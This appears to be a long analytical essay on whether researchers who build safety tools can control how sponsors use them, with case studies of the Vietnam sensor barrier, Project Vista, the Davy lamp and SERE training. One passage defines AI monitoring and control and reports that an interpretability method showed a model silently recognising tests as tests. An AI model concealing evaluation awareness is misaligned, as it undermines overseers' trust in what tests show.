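# Can researchers who build safety tools for powerful institutions control how those tools are used?

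## What control over a tool consists of

People who build safety devices seldom operate them. A mining company buys the safety lamp, an army buys the lock for its weapons, and a technology company installs the program that monitors its AI systems. The buyer has its own aims and may use the device for another purpose. During the Vietnam War, for example, scientists proposed a sensor barrier as an alternative to bombing, and the US military used the sensors to choose bombing targets. The builder's problem is how to keep some say in how a tool is used once a more powerful institution has it. Researchers who build AI safety tools now face the same problem, because the institutions with the most use for their work are AI companies and governments.

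A *safety tool* is a device, method or program built to reduce harm. Its *sponsor* is the institution that pays for it, buys it or operates it. *Redirection* happens when the sponsor uses the tool for a purpose that the builders did not intend or had ruled out. It need not involve bad faith, and people can disagree about whether it has happened. For example, some software searches online advertisements for victims of human trafficking. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) point out that the features developers treat as warning signs in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. The same search can therefore lead the police to a victim or to a sex worker who wants no contact with them, and a builder who objects to the second use will struggle to argue that the software is doing anything new.

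Good intentions give a builder little control over how a tool is used. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones (2026) argues that researchers' intentions account for only a small part of their responsibility, because harms arise later, as other people take up the work and repurpose it. Control depends on what the builder can still do once others are using the tool.

### Four kinds of hold

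A builder can keep some control over how a tool is later used by holding legal rights to it, possessing the working system, seeing how the sponsor uses it, or being able to refuse cooperation that the sponsor needs. Most builders have some combination of these, and a weakness in one often makes another ineffective.

Legal rights come from patents, copyright, licences and contracts. These rights can be weak against a government. Under the US statute *Patent and copyright cases*, published by GovInfo, if the federal government uses a patented invention without a licence, the inventor can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation", but the government can keep using the invention.

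Under American defence procurement rules, a software builder's rights depend largely on who paid for the work. The table summarises the standard contract clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), and the regulation behind it, *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*.

| Who paid | What the government may do | What the builder can restrict |
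|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Use it "for any purpose whatsoever" | Nothing, unless the government agrees |
| Government and builder together | Anything within government; after a period, normally five years, anything at all | Commercial use, during that period |
| The builder alone, for software not on public sale | Run it on one computer at a time, with limited copying and modification | Copying and disclosure |
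| Any source, for a commercial product | Whatever the licence allows | Whatever uses the government will agree to exclude |

The third row protects the builder less than it seems to, because its limits cover the number of machines and who can see the code, but not what the software is used for. The clause also bars the parties from agreeing to anything less than those rights, which leaves little room to ban particular uses, and the licence is irrevocable. The builder has the best chance of getting a *use restriction*, a term that forbids named uses, with a commercial product. Even then, the regulation directs officials to accept the ordinary public licence only if it meets their needs and is consistent with procurement law.

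### Why contracts run out

Even if the builder gets a use restriction, it will cover only the uses that somebody thought of. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) starts from the observation that real contracts are vague and omit things that later matter. Somebody must then decide about whatever the contract omits, and Hart calls the right to do so the residual control right. He proposes that ownership consists of this right, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

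His example is a power company that builds a plant beside a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the problem is high-ash coal, which is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and which the contract permits. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because there is no other mine near the plant. If the company had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the switch itself.

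A licence for a safety tool may not cover every use. It might forbid an employer to run a monitor on its own staff but not mention contractors' staff. If the employer has its own copy, it decides whether to monitor them. If the builder runs the software as a service (*hosted access*), the builder can refuse to process the new data. Who holds the software therefore matters most for uses nobody foresaw. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language account of Hart's prize, draws the general lesson that a contract which cannot specify what the parties should do must specify who decides when they disagree.

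Longer contracts help only to a limited extent. Hart describes American private-prison contracts that cover food, hygiene, health care and recreation in detail but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards, where prisoners most need protection.

A serious theoretical objection is that a sufficiently clever contract could substitute for ownership, as Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999. In Hart's version, the mine manager states her cost of supplying coal, and the plant may accept the figure or challenge it with a lower one. If the plant challenges, she pays a large fine and may then sell at a price halfway between the two figures. She would lose money on that sale if her stated cost were true, so selling reveals that she lied, and the plant collects her fine. If she declines to sell, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. She therefore does best to state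 her true cost from the start, and the contract can rely on a fact that no court could have checked. Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way, and he concludes that people are less rational than the theory requires. The scheme also requires both sides to know the fact in dispute, and a builder of safety tools often has no idea what the sponsor is doing.

Being able to see how a tool is used is a separate part of control, because a restriction that nobody can check depends on the sponsor's goodwill. Garcia, Impett and colleagues warn in *AI for Peace*, the description of a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that armed forces may adapt research without the researchers' knowledge or consent. A builder who hosts a tool can usually see some of the traffic, but much less if the sponsor insists on running it inside a closed network.

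Refusal can work even for a builder with no legal rights. Hart notes that a power plant's owner would gain little by buying a coal mine if the mine's manager were irreplaceable, since she could still demand a fortune to change the coal. A sponsor that owns every line of code may likewise need the people who wrote it to repair and update it. To avoid such dependence, the plant's owner may choose a site between several mines and accept higher transport costs. An army or a company can pay a second supplier, train its own staff or demand the source code. The builder's refusal therefore probably hurts the sponsor most early on, before it has taken these precautions. Hart's parties are haggling over price, however, whereas a builder with a principled objection wants the use to stop. The builder can use bargaining power to stop it, or to get paid for dropping the objection.

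### What the AI tools do, and who wants them

A *monitoring tool* watches the actions of AI systems or the people using them and flags some of those actions. In a common setup, a second AI model reads the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and alerts a person when something looks wrong. *AI control* is the wider set of measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm even if nobody can trust its goals. Besides monitoring, it includes limiting which files and accounts the system can reach and holding risky actions until a person approves them.

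An *interpretability tool* lets people read, and sometimes change, what happens inside a model. A language model works on long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand directly. One recent method translates them into ordinary sentences. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, this method helped auditors examine Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release, and showed that the model had recognised some tests as tests without saying so in its output.

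The companies that train large models are major users of such tools, and often build them too. Anthropic has a team developing interpretability methods on its own models. Its alignment researchers have also built Petri, which audits a model's behaviour automatically, and the company has released a related tool, Bloom, as open source. Publishing code lets outsiders inspect and improve it, but the publisher gives up nearly all control over its later use. Other users include businesses that run AI agents and government bodies that test or deploy models. Demand is likely to grow as the tools become more practical. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes moving a team towards safety problems that it can test on today's models. Tools that work on today's models are useful to whoever runs those models, including for purposes the tools' builders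 would dislike. For example, a program that checks an AI agent's messages for signs of sabotage can also check an employee's.

When the builder and sponsor belong to the same company, the sponsor usually starts with three of the four holds, because the employer owns the code, runs the system and keeps the records. The researcher may know a lot about how colleagues use the tool, but only while employed there. The fourth hold is refusal, and its strength depends on how hard the researcher would be to replace.

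### Responsibility without power

The usual response to "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful applications, has been to make researchers more aware of the danger. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 ICLR paper, argues that awareness is not the main constraint, because researchers often lack the institutional capacity to influence how others deploy their work. It calls this mismatch between ethical responsibility and practical control the *dual-use agency gap*, and attributes it to "epistemic distance", the growing separation between the places where people do AI research and the places where institutions use it. This separation means that researchers lose sight of how their work is used and so cannot contest it.

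Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* and want institutions to give review bodies a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research. To illustrate the need, they use a simple model in which responsibility is divided equally among *n* actors and each link between them holds with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then α^(n−1)/n, or about 13% with six actors and α at 0.95. A veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model defines a veto as fully enforceable. The formula shows how quickly enforceable responsibility shrinks as the chain gets longer, but it is not evidence that a real veto would hold against a determined sponsor.

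Researchers' lack of power does not fully explain missing safeguards, either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 57% acknowledge that others could misuse the work, while 15% report a concrete countermeasure. Among the 31 papers that acknowledge the danger, 77% report no countermeasure. The researchers had direct control over what they published, though some may have withheld code for safety without saying so, since 43% of the papers release none.

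Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, dispute the idea that researchers are helpless. They grant that individuals rarely take part in decisions about military attacks, but find "tangible leverages" in collective action. Their best-known example is the campaign by Google employees against renewing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone imagery. According to the paper, the campaign slowed Google's move towards military work. Google nevertheless later signed a cloud contract with the Israeli government and military. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also stress that researchers have unequal power to act, since a tenured professor can risk a protest that a student on a visa cannot.

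More power for builders would also not automatically produce more restraint. In fourteen interviews with people who design and govern anti-trafficking systems, Do-Ngoc and Carmel found sincere ethical commitment, but also that people's professions and institutions shaped which problems they noticed. Some concerns made it into the design, while others were scaled down, postponed or dropped. The agency gap seems most convincing as an account of a lone employee or academic far from where the tool is used. It fits less well where builders can act together, or where they never tried to use the control they had.

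### Judging the cases

Four questions make it possible to compare a wartime sensor network with an AI monitor.

1. Did anyone write the purpose down in a form that bound the sponsor? A contract term or a law can do this. A builder's proposal, speech or private understanding with an official cannot.
2. Who held the tool? The test is whether the sponsor could run it without the builder's help.
3. Who could see its use? A builder or an independent inspector might have had a view of it, or the sponsor alone.
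4. What would the builder's refusal have cost the sponsor? The answer depends on the substitutes available at the time, and can change within months.

Each verdict is about the safeguard, not the builder or the sponsor. A safeguard *held* if the sponsor kept to the agreed purpose for the whole period on record. It *held for a time* if it kept the sponsor from redirecting the tool until the sponsor found a way around it, replaced the builder or had the terms changed. It *failed* if the sponsor redirected the tool and the safeguard made no real difference. A safeguard that the sponsor never wanted to break also counts as having held, but this is weak evidence that it works, so the most informative cases are those in which the sponsor had a strong reason to break it.

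Such cases are not a fair sample, because redirection that ends in scandal produces hearings, leaks and memoirs, while a clause that quietly put an official off an idea, or a project that its builders declined to start, leaves almost no record. Sahoo and colleagues, who want more vetoes, acknowledge that researchers still need to document and analyse real veto decisions. Secrecy also hides failures. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that technology companies until recently kept their military work as confidential as they could. Nobody knows whether more successes or failures are missing, so the proportion of failures among famous cases is a poor guide to a new builder's odds. The cases are better evidence of how a safeguard failed and what the sponsor had to do to get past it.

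## The Vietnam sensor barrier, proposed as an alternative to bombing

In the summer of 1966, scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the bombing of North Vietnam was failing. They proposed a barrier of mines, sensors and air strikes across the routes into South Vietnam, and many hoped it would let the government stop the bombing. The military built parts of the barrier and used them in addition to the bombing. The scientists had far better access than most researchers who build safety tools. They held security clearances, and their leaders could speak directly to the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara.

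Many of the scientists who proposed the barrier belonged to JASON, a group of academics, mainly physicists, who met each summer to study military problems. Members chose their own topics after briefings from officials, according to *An Insider's Account*, the physicist Seymour Deitchman's recollections of the 1966 study. That year they worked with a group from Harvard and MIT that included George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser. Kistiakowsky opposed the escalation of the war but hoped to change policy from inside.

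The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, had begun in March 1965 to cut the flow of troops and supplies to the South and push North Vietnam towards negotiations. The scientists reported that it had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting, according to the historian Sarah Bridger (2011) in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. Soviet and Chinese aid had made up for the damage, infiltration had accelerated, and heavier bombing seemed unlikely to do better.

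A barrier offered another way to reduce infiltration. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested 160 miles of minefields, barbed wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. The idea, according to Correll's *Igloo White* (2004), was that the bombing of the North could stop if the barrier worked. Deitchman similarly remembers that JASON wanted a barrier to "ease the pressure to bomb the supply sources in the North itself".

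### What the scientists designed

The design appeared in August 1966 in report S-255, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966). It had two zones. The first, about 100 kilometres long and 20 wide, would stop people on foot. It would run along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between North and South Vietnam, and on into Laos. The second, about 100 kilometres by 40, would stop trucks on the Laotian roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply network.

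In the first zone, aircraft would scatter small mines called Gravel over the trails and the slopes around them. A Gravel mine could blow off the foot of anyone who stepped on it. Sensors would detect the explosions and radio a patrol aircraft, which would call in planes to drop cluster bombs and more mines on the area. In the second zone, sensors placed every mile or so along the roads would detect the sound of trucks, and strike aircraft would attack with cluster bombs.

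| Component | Quantity | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel mines | 20 million a month | Close trails to people on foot and harass road traffic |
| "Button bomblets", the size of an aspirin | Possibly 25 million a month | Make a noise underfoot that sensors could hear |
| Acoustic sensors | 1,600 a month | Detect explosions and trucks |
| Cluster bombs | 10,000 a month | Hit the area around a detection |
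| Strike flights | 500 a month | Deliver the cluster bombs |
| Patrol aircraft | A fleet of 68 | Monitor the sensors day and night and direct the strikes |

Deitchman and colleagues put the operating cost at about $800 million a year, excluding munitions factories, aircraft and aircraft losses. By far the largest part would go on Gravel and cluster bombs. The sensors could give only a rough location, so the design relied on weapons that cover a wide area. Each cluster bomb held roughly 600 bomblets filled with steel pellets, and the plan would have used about six million of them a month.

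The report called the foot-traffic zone "virtually unpopulated". Elsewhere it gave the region's population density as up to about 20 people per square mile. At that density, as many as 15,000 people could have lived in the zone, although the report noted that many villages were deserted.

The scientists expected North Vietnam to find countermeasures, perhaps within a few months. Troops could sweep the mines, dig shelters or trick the sensors. The scientists therefore described a continuing "battle of the barrier", with new mines and sensors arriving as the old ones stopped working. They also warned that success would be hard to recognise, because supplies already on the trail would hide the barrier's effect for some time.

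In private, the scientists gave the barrier poor odds. Deitchman recalls that McNamara decided to go ahead at a meeting in a house on Cape Cod in early September 1966, although the scientists had told him the barrier had "about a one in twenty chance of success". He warns that his memory may be faulty after nearly forty years, but others also described serious doubts. Kistiakowsky told the journalist Elinor Langer, in *Presidential Advisors* (1971), that the group hotly debated whether to present the plan at all. They urged McNamara to commission a larger study first, but he thought it would take too long. In *Letter From the Ambassador to Laos*, William Sullivan, the US ambassador, reported that Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist who worked on S-255, had taken him aside and called the proposal totally impractical, but would not oppose it because he could think of nothing better.

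### How the alternative became an addition

The scientists presented their findings to McNamara on 30 August 1966. Four days later he sent the barrier proposal to the heads of the armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966), who replied on 17 September. They noted that the barrier, as McNamara had described it, "is not offered as a substitute" for any major military effort in North or South Vietnam, and they agreed. They also asked that it not take munitions or strike forces from other operations. Kistiakowsky wanted the barrier to replace the bombing, but less than three weeks after the presentation, McNamara had already told the Chiefs that it was not offered for that purpose.

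Civilian officials still had some hope that the barrier could replace the bombing of the North. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, told Sullivan that the Pentagon was considering suspending that bombing once a barrier was in place. Sullivan objected that a pause in the North would soon create pressure to stop bombing Laos as well, and that the truck barrier could not work without strikes in Laos.

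Kistiakowsky tried to protect the original aim. When McNamara asked him to advise the task force building the barrier, Kistiakowsky telephoned to ask whether he agreed that it should make the bombing of the North unnecessary. By Kistiakowsky's account, which Bridger quotes, McNamara promised that if the barrier succeeded, he would "make an effort" to use it to end the bombing. Kistiakowsky relied on this promise when he took the job and recruited JASON members. The promise was a weak safeguard because it bound only one official, committed him only to try, and applied only if the barrier worked, which was unlikely.

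Senior officers disliked the project from the start. The Pacific commander, Admiral Sharp, doubted that it would slow infiltration "even initially". General Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, suspected that "certain parties" wanted to use the barrier to end the bombing of the North, an idea he considered completely unrealistic. He also thought it unwise to let scientists become deeply involved in how the military used the equipment. In the summer of 1967 the Marines were given the job of building the section below the DMZ. They objected to the concept and had to divert troops they could hardly spare.

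Meanwhile, the scientists were becoming less important to the project. In January 1967 the White House gave the project the highest national priority for spending. The task force set up its own engineering directorate and brought in engineers from military laboratories and defence contractors, including Texas Instruments and General Dynamics. Kistiakowsky kept pressing for a reduction in the bombing, but McNamara replied that the barrier first had to prove militarily effective. By July 1967 Kistiakowsky was so anxious for a bombing halt that he was willing to let someone claim the barrier would work without knowing whether it would.

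In January 1968 the military sent sensors intended for the DMZ to Khe Sanh, a Marine outpost under siege. There they helped the defenders locate North Vietnamese troops and direct fire at them. According to Correll, even the Marines found the sensors very effective, but Bridger cites a Pentagon report from that April which called intelligence based on them questionable. Near Khe Sanh, artillery and passing aircraft kept setting them off. When the siege ended, work on the DMZ section did not resume, and the Pentagon approved plans to use the technology in ground operations across South Vietnam.

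McNamara left office on 29 February 1968, and his promise lapsed. The anti-truck system in Laos continued as Igloo White under the Air Force, the service that had most opposed the barrier. The Seventh Air Force, which controlled air strikes on the trail, ruled that Igloo White would "augment, not replace" its other attacks there.

The bombing of North Vietnam stopped in 1968 for about four years. The barrier probably had little to do with this, since the DMZ section was unfinished and officials had wanted proof of success before giving up any bombing. The air campaign moved to the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where the sensors helped locate targets.

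### Kistiakowsky's resignation

By the autumn of 1967, most of the scientists on the advisory committee had lost faith in the project. One of them, the Caltech physicist Fredrik Zachariasen, told Kistiakowsky that he would not help with something the government meant to use "merely as an additional escalatory step". Several members wanted the whole committee to resign. Kistiakowsky thought each person should decide alone, but he warned McNamara that a mass resignation was possible.

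He announced his own resignation to the committee on 13 January 1968. He wrote that he vehemently opposed the Vietnam policy and could no longer be even a minor party to it, and he gave no polite excuse such as illness or family business. In the interview with Langer, he said he had decided it was "completely futile to continue" after seeing McNamara "essentially fired from his job". In December 1967, he had written to McNamara that under existing policies the barrier project would "tend to further expand the war".

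Kistiakowsky did not want publicity. He sent a carefully worded letter to about a hundred acquaintances, and told a colleague that publishing it might make him less useful to a presidential candidate. He also had to be careful about classified information. About seventy people wrote back in support, and many explained why they were keeping their own advisory posts. Most of the committee also stayed, at least for a while. President Johnson's announcement in March that he would not seek re-election gave them hope that policy might change. The press reported Kistiakowsky's resignation that month, against his wishes. The task force continued for several more years.

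### What Igloo White counted as success

The Igloo White network contained about 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. Their batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. Analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction from the order in which it set off the sensors. Strike aircraft could sometimes reach the convoy within five minutes.

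The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Few outsiders believed the figures. Correll quotes Senate staff who said the latest annual total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%, which would reduce 20,000 trucks to 5,000. But the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. The published figures do not show how many of the trucks aircraft found through the sensors, so even an accurate total would not settle how well Igloo White worked.

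The dispute also shows how much the barrier's aim had changed. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the advisory committee, had pictured a barrier so dangerous that the trucks would stay away, "so you don't hurt anybody". By that standard, a season in which aircraft hit 20,000 trucks was a failure, though the Air Force considered it a record year.

### Was the barrier redirected?

S-255 called for air strikes from the beginning, and for weapons that hit everything in an area, so the military did not turn a peaceful barrier into a bombing aid. When an Air Force general explained Igloo White to reporters in 1971, he gave the same reason for using such weapons that the scientists had given in 1966, which was that the sensors could not show exactly where a truck was. In Laos the system did much of what its designers had described.

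Kistiakowsky and most of his committee wanted the barrier to replace the bombing of the North, but the military added it to the existing effort. This redirected the barrier from the use they intended, but they had not ruled it out in writing. S-255 expressed the hope that less infiltration would let the war "taper off", but its four recommendations covered better intelligence, a task force to design the barrier, faster development of mines and sensors, and ways to monitor the results. None asked for less bombing, so a sponsor could have followed all four and bombed the North as heavily as before. The Harvard and MIT group's draft plan for the summer study had even listed further escalation among the options to examine.

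The sensors' move to Khe Sanh is harder to judge because not all of the builders objected to it. Deitchman, who had helped devise the barrier and had carried messages about it from McNamara to Westmoreland, thought the sensors had been "very instrumental" in ending the siege and took some credit for their use there. The builders of a tool may intend it for different purposes, which makes it easier for the sponsor to find a builder who approves of a new use.

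Much of this was foreseeable in 1966. The scientists' own report on the bombing said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had never fully accepted limits on the air campaign and wanted a much larger one, so the officers who would operate the barrier were the people least likely to treat it as a reason to stop bombing. The chiefs also observed, in a secret memorandum the scientists may not have seen, that the barrier's components would be useful "regardless of the success of the entire project". One JASON member, the physicist Freeman Dyson, refused to join the project. He agreed that defending a frontier was morally better than battering a whole country, but thought the barrier's ends were "illusory".

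### Did the advisers lend the war legitimacy?

The public learned about JASON's role in 1971, when the *New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war. Protests followed in the United States and Europe. In April 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University for four days. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes how activists stopped Gell-Mann from lecturing in Paris that June when he would not discuss his advisory work. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early after another JASON physicist, Sidney Drell, refused a similar request. In September a conference in Trieste ended in clashes with the police.

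The critics argued that well-meaning advisers had made the war look more reasonable while helping the military fight it. Some of the European protesters had investigated American weapons for an unofficial war crimes tribunal founded by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and concluded that fragmentation bombs served mainly to kill people. They considered JASON's influence an illusion and thought scientists could achieve more by publishing evidence from outside government. A group of radical American scientists added that JASON debated how to carry out military policy but did not dispute its objectives, and that private conscience was a poor safeguard when the results could kill so many people.

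JASON's defenders answered that insiders could prevent worse things, and their best example was a study of nuclear weapons. In 1966 Dyson heard an official suggest that it might be good to "throw in a nuke now and then". He and three other members wrote a report, dated March 1967, on what would happen if the United States used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They left out moral arguments because they expected military readers to distrust them. They found that the weapons would work poorly against small groups hidden in jungle, and that if the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam with nuclear weapons in return, about a hundred small warheads could wipe out American fighting capability in Vietnam. They concluded that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

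It is unclear whether the report changed anything. Deitchman heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966, and inferred that JASON's work had had the desired effect. But Bridger notes that most scholars believe Johnson and McNamara firmly opposed nuclear use anyway. McNamara did not remember the report, and Dyson never learned whether anyone had read it. Officers also looked at nuclear options again during the siege of Khe Sanh. Still, a study like this is less likely to be redirected than a weapons system, because officials who disliked its conclusion could ignore it but gained no new weapon from it.

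The critics' case is stronger on the barrier, because officials could accept the scientists' technology without following their political advice. They did the same with a later report, from the spring of 1968. In it, the president's science advisers, two of whom had worked on S-255, argued that more bombing of the North would achieve little, and made six technical recommendations, including work on laser-guided bombs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs accepted the recommendations but rejected the report's conclusions. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson that he had concentrated on the technical points because they were uncontroversial. Another JASON member, Donald Glaser, later complained that military planners "used us technically but didn't listen to us".

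Kistiakowsky's position also helped keep opposition quiet. In 1965 a White House aide had recommended courting him, because he could stop other Cambridge academics from "straying too far off the reservation". In November 1967, while still working on the barrier, he declined to join a colleague's antiwar effort because he did not want to endanger the project. He had known when he took the job that it would limit what he could say about the war, and the inside influence he got in return achieved very little on the barrier. The scientists who stayed silent gave up the chance to try the protesters' methods, though those methods might not have stopped the bombing any sooner.

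### An earlier case: Project Vista

American physicists had tried a similar substitution fifteen years earlier. Project Vista, a 1951 study run by the California Institute of Technology, looked for ways to defend Western Europe against a larger Soviet army. Official strategy was to threaten the Soviet Union with long-range bombers and very large bombs. Some of the scientists feared that this left leaders to choose between doing nothing and starting an all-out nuclear war. Vista proposed developing smaller, tactical nuclear weapons for the US Army.

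The Air Force, which had sponsored the study, saw the proposal as a threat to its bombers' supply of uranium and plutonium. It refused to accept the report, and all copies were destroyed or lost inside the Pentagon, according to Holbrow in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (2006). Secrecy rules kept the scientists from making their case to outsiders. The Army still got tactical nuclear weapons, which Holbrow lists among the study's outcomes. But the military also kept large weapons, and a 1957 Navy study led to the Polaris submarine, whose missiles carried one-megaton warheads. As with the barrier, the military acquired the proposed alternative without giving up what it was supposed to replace.

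### The four questions

No document bound the sponsor to the barrier's intended purpose. McNamara had made Kistiakowsky a promise by telephone, but according to the written record, the barrier would replace nothing. Strictly speaking, McNamara never broke his promise, because it depended on the barrier succeeding, which it never did. The promise still failed as a safeguard because it did not affect how the military used the sensors.

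The military owned the sensors, aircraft and control centre, and by 1967 it had its own engineers and suppliers to improve them.

The scientists could see much of how the system was used. The advisory committee met McNamara regularly, and several members went to Vietnam in February 1968 to help install it. But they could not tell the public what they saw. President Nixon did not acknowledge American military involvement in Laos until March 1970, and Igloo White received little outside scrutiny before then.

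A refusal by JASON would have hurt the sponsor most in early September 1966, when McNamara was dissatisfied with the bombing and eager for something new, and a parallel group studying a conventional fence had not produced a final report. By January 1968, when Kistiakowsky left, the project could continue without him. One JASON member told *Science* anonymously in 1973 that the group should have turned McNamara down in 1966 and announced its refusal publicly.

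## How to foresee the ways a safety tool can be turned

Builders usually have the most influence before a sponsor adopts their tool, so that is when to work out how the sponsor might redirect it. Past cases suggest five possibilities to check.

| Route | Ask before handing over the tool | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| *Addition*: the sponsor keeps the harmful practice and adds the tool to it | What will the sponsor stop doing, and has it agreed to this in writing? | The tool is in use and the old practice continues |
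| *Risk compensation*: the sponsor accepts a greater danger because the tool offers protection | What does the sponsor avoid today because it is too dangerous? | The sponsor starts doing it, and total harm does not fall |
| *Reversal*: somebody uses protective knowledge to cause the harm | Does the tool contain a working description of the harm? | People with no protective job ask for that description |
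| *Function creep*: the sponsor gradually extends the tool or its data to new targets | Who else would want this, and what would stop them? | New users or targets appear without a fresh decision |
| *Hollowing out*: the sponsor installs the tool, then disables it or leaves it without effect | What does the tool cost its operators, and who would notice if they switched it off? | The operators' routine is the same as before |

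The US military's use of the Vietnam barrier alongside the bombing is an example of addition. Function creep is common with personal data, as when police obtained records that a government had collected to trace Covid contacts. A miner's lamp, a military training course and the locks on nuclear missiles make the other routes easier to understand.

### The Davy lamp and gassier mines

Coal seams release firedamp, a gas made mostly of methane that can explode when mixed with air. Miners around 1800 worked by candlelight, and candle flames started most explosions. Major accidents alone killed 558 people in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum. An explosion at Felling Colliery near Gateshead killed 92 men and boys in 1812. History Today's *Davy's lamp described* recounts the search for a safer lamp that followed. The doctor William Reid Clanny and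 the engineer George Stephenson each designed one, as did the chemist Humphry Davy in 1815.

Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Firedamp could pass through the mesh and burn inside the lamp, but the metal absorbed so much heat that the flame could not spread to the gas outside. The flame also looked different in firedamp, so miners could see when to leave.

In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, the mining engineer John Buddle told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that he believed the lamp had made explosions much less common. But he had also looked at deaths over the previous 34 years, and miners had used the lamp for less than half of that time. On average, he said, "the loss of life has been nearly about the same". He attributed this to owners now working far more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp.

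Before 1815, the only alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, a hand-turned wheel that gave off sparks. It needed two people working in turns, gave very little light and could still set off the gas. The Davy lamp cost five or six shillings. Sinking a new pit could cost more than £30,000, and no insurer would cover a coal mine against fire or flooding. An owner whose pit was idle because of gas therefore had a lot to gain from such a cheap lamp. Buddle told the committee that owners had reopened old collieries, and that some of the best coal would have stayed in the ground without the lamp.

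Economists and psychologists call this *risk compensation*, meaning that people take more risk when something protects them. In the usual example, a driver wearing a seat belt goes faster and bears part of the extra danger. In the coalfield, the owner decided to open a gassy seam, but the miners bore the danger.

Buddle's comparison does not show that the lamp made mining more dangerous for each miner. If a coalfield doubled both its output and its workforce while the number of deaths stayed the same, each miner's chance of dying would halve, and so would the number of deaths per ton of coal. Buddle gave no output or employment figures for the years before the lamp, so we can't tell from his evidence how far growth explains the steady death toll. The new and reopened collieries probably increased both output and employment, so the average shift may well have become safer. But the lamp was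 invented to reduce the number of people killed, and if Buddle's figures are right, it had not done so.

Risk compensation was probably not the only cause. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, describes an 1845 petition in which 3,000 Durham colliers blamed fatal accidents on bad ventilation. Buddle, whose work included valuing collieries, had less reason than the miners to blame the owners. The lamp also had faults. Hansard records that in 1886 the MP for Morpeth asked about an explosion that had killed 38 people at a colliery said to use Davy lamps. He cited royal commission experiments that found the lamp "utterly unsafe" in an air current faster than six feet per second. The ventilation that cleared gas from a mine could therefore make the lamp more dangerous. The Engineer complained in 1866, when about 1,000 British miners were dying each year, that the lamp's poor light indirectly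 cost many lives.

A builder in 1815 could have foreseen the reopening of dangerous pits by asking which ones the owners had closed because of gas. Forbidding misuse of the lamp would not have helped, because the owners used it as Davy intended. A useful rule would have had to cover the mine, for instance by requiring minimum ventilation before anyone worked a gassy seam. To tell whether the lamp was saving lives, somebody would also have needed to record deaths, output and the number of miners from the start.

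### Training against torture becomes a source of methods

The US military runs courses called Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) to prepare its personnel for capture by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. In the resistance phase, instructors acting as captors have stripped students, hooded them, disrupted their sleep, slapped them and forced them to hold painful positions. The Navy's school also subjected some students to waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traces the techniques partly to methods that Chinese interrogators used to extract false confessions during the Korean War.

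The schools took precautions with these exercises. Staff screened students medically and psychologically, and limited how often, how long and how hard instructors could apply some techniques. Psychologists stood by to intervene. Students took part voluntarily and could say a special phrase to make the instructors stop.

To teach resistance, the SERE schools needed a detailed account of how to abuse a prisoner. In December 2001 the office of the Pentagon's chief lawyer asked the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, which oversees SERE, for information on the "exploitation" of detainees. In July 2002 the office asked for more, and the agency supplied extracts from lesson plans, a list of physical and psychological pressures, and a psychologist's memo on how the training affected students. The official who made the request later confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse engineer" the techniques.

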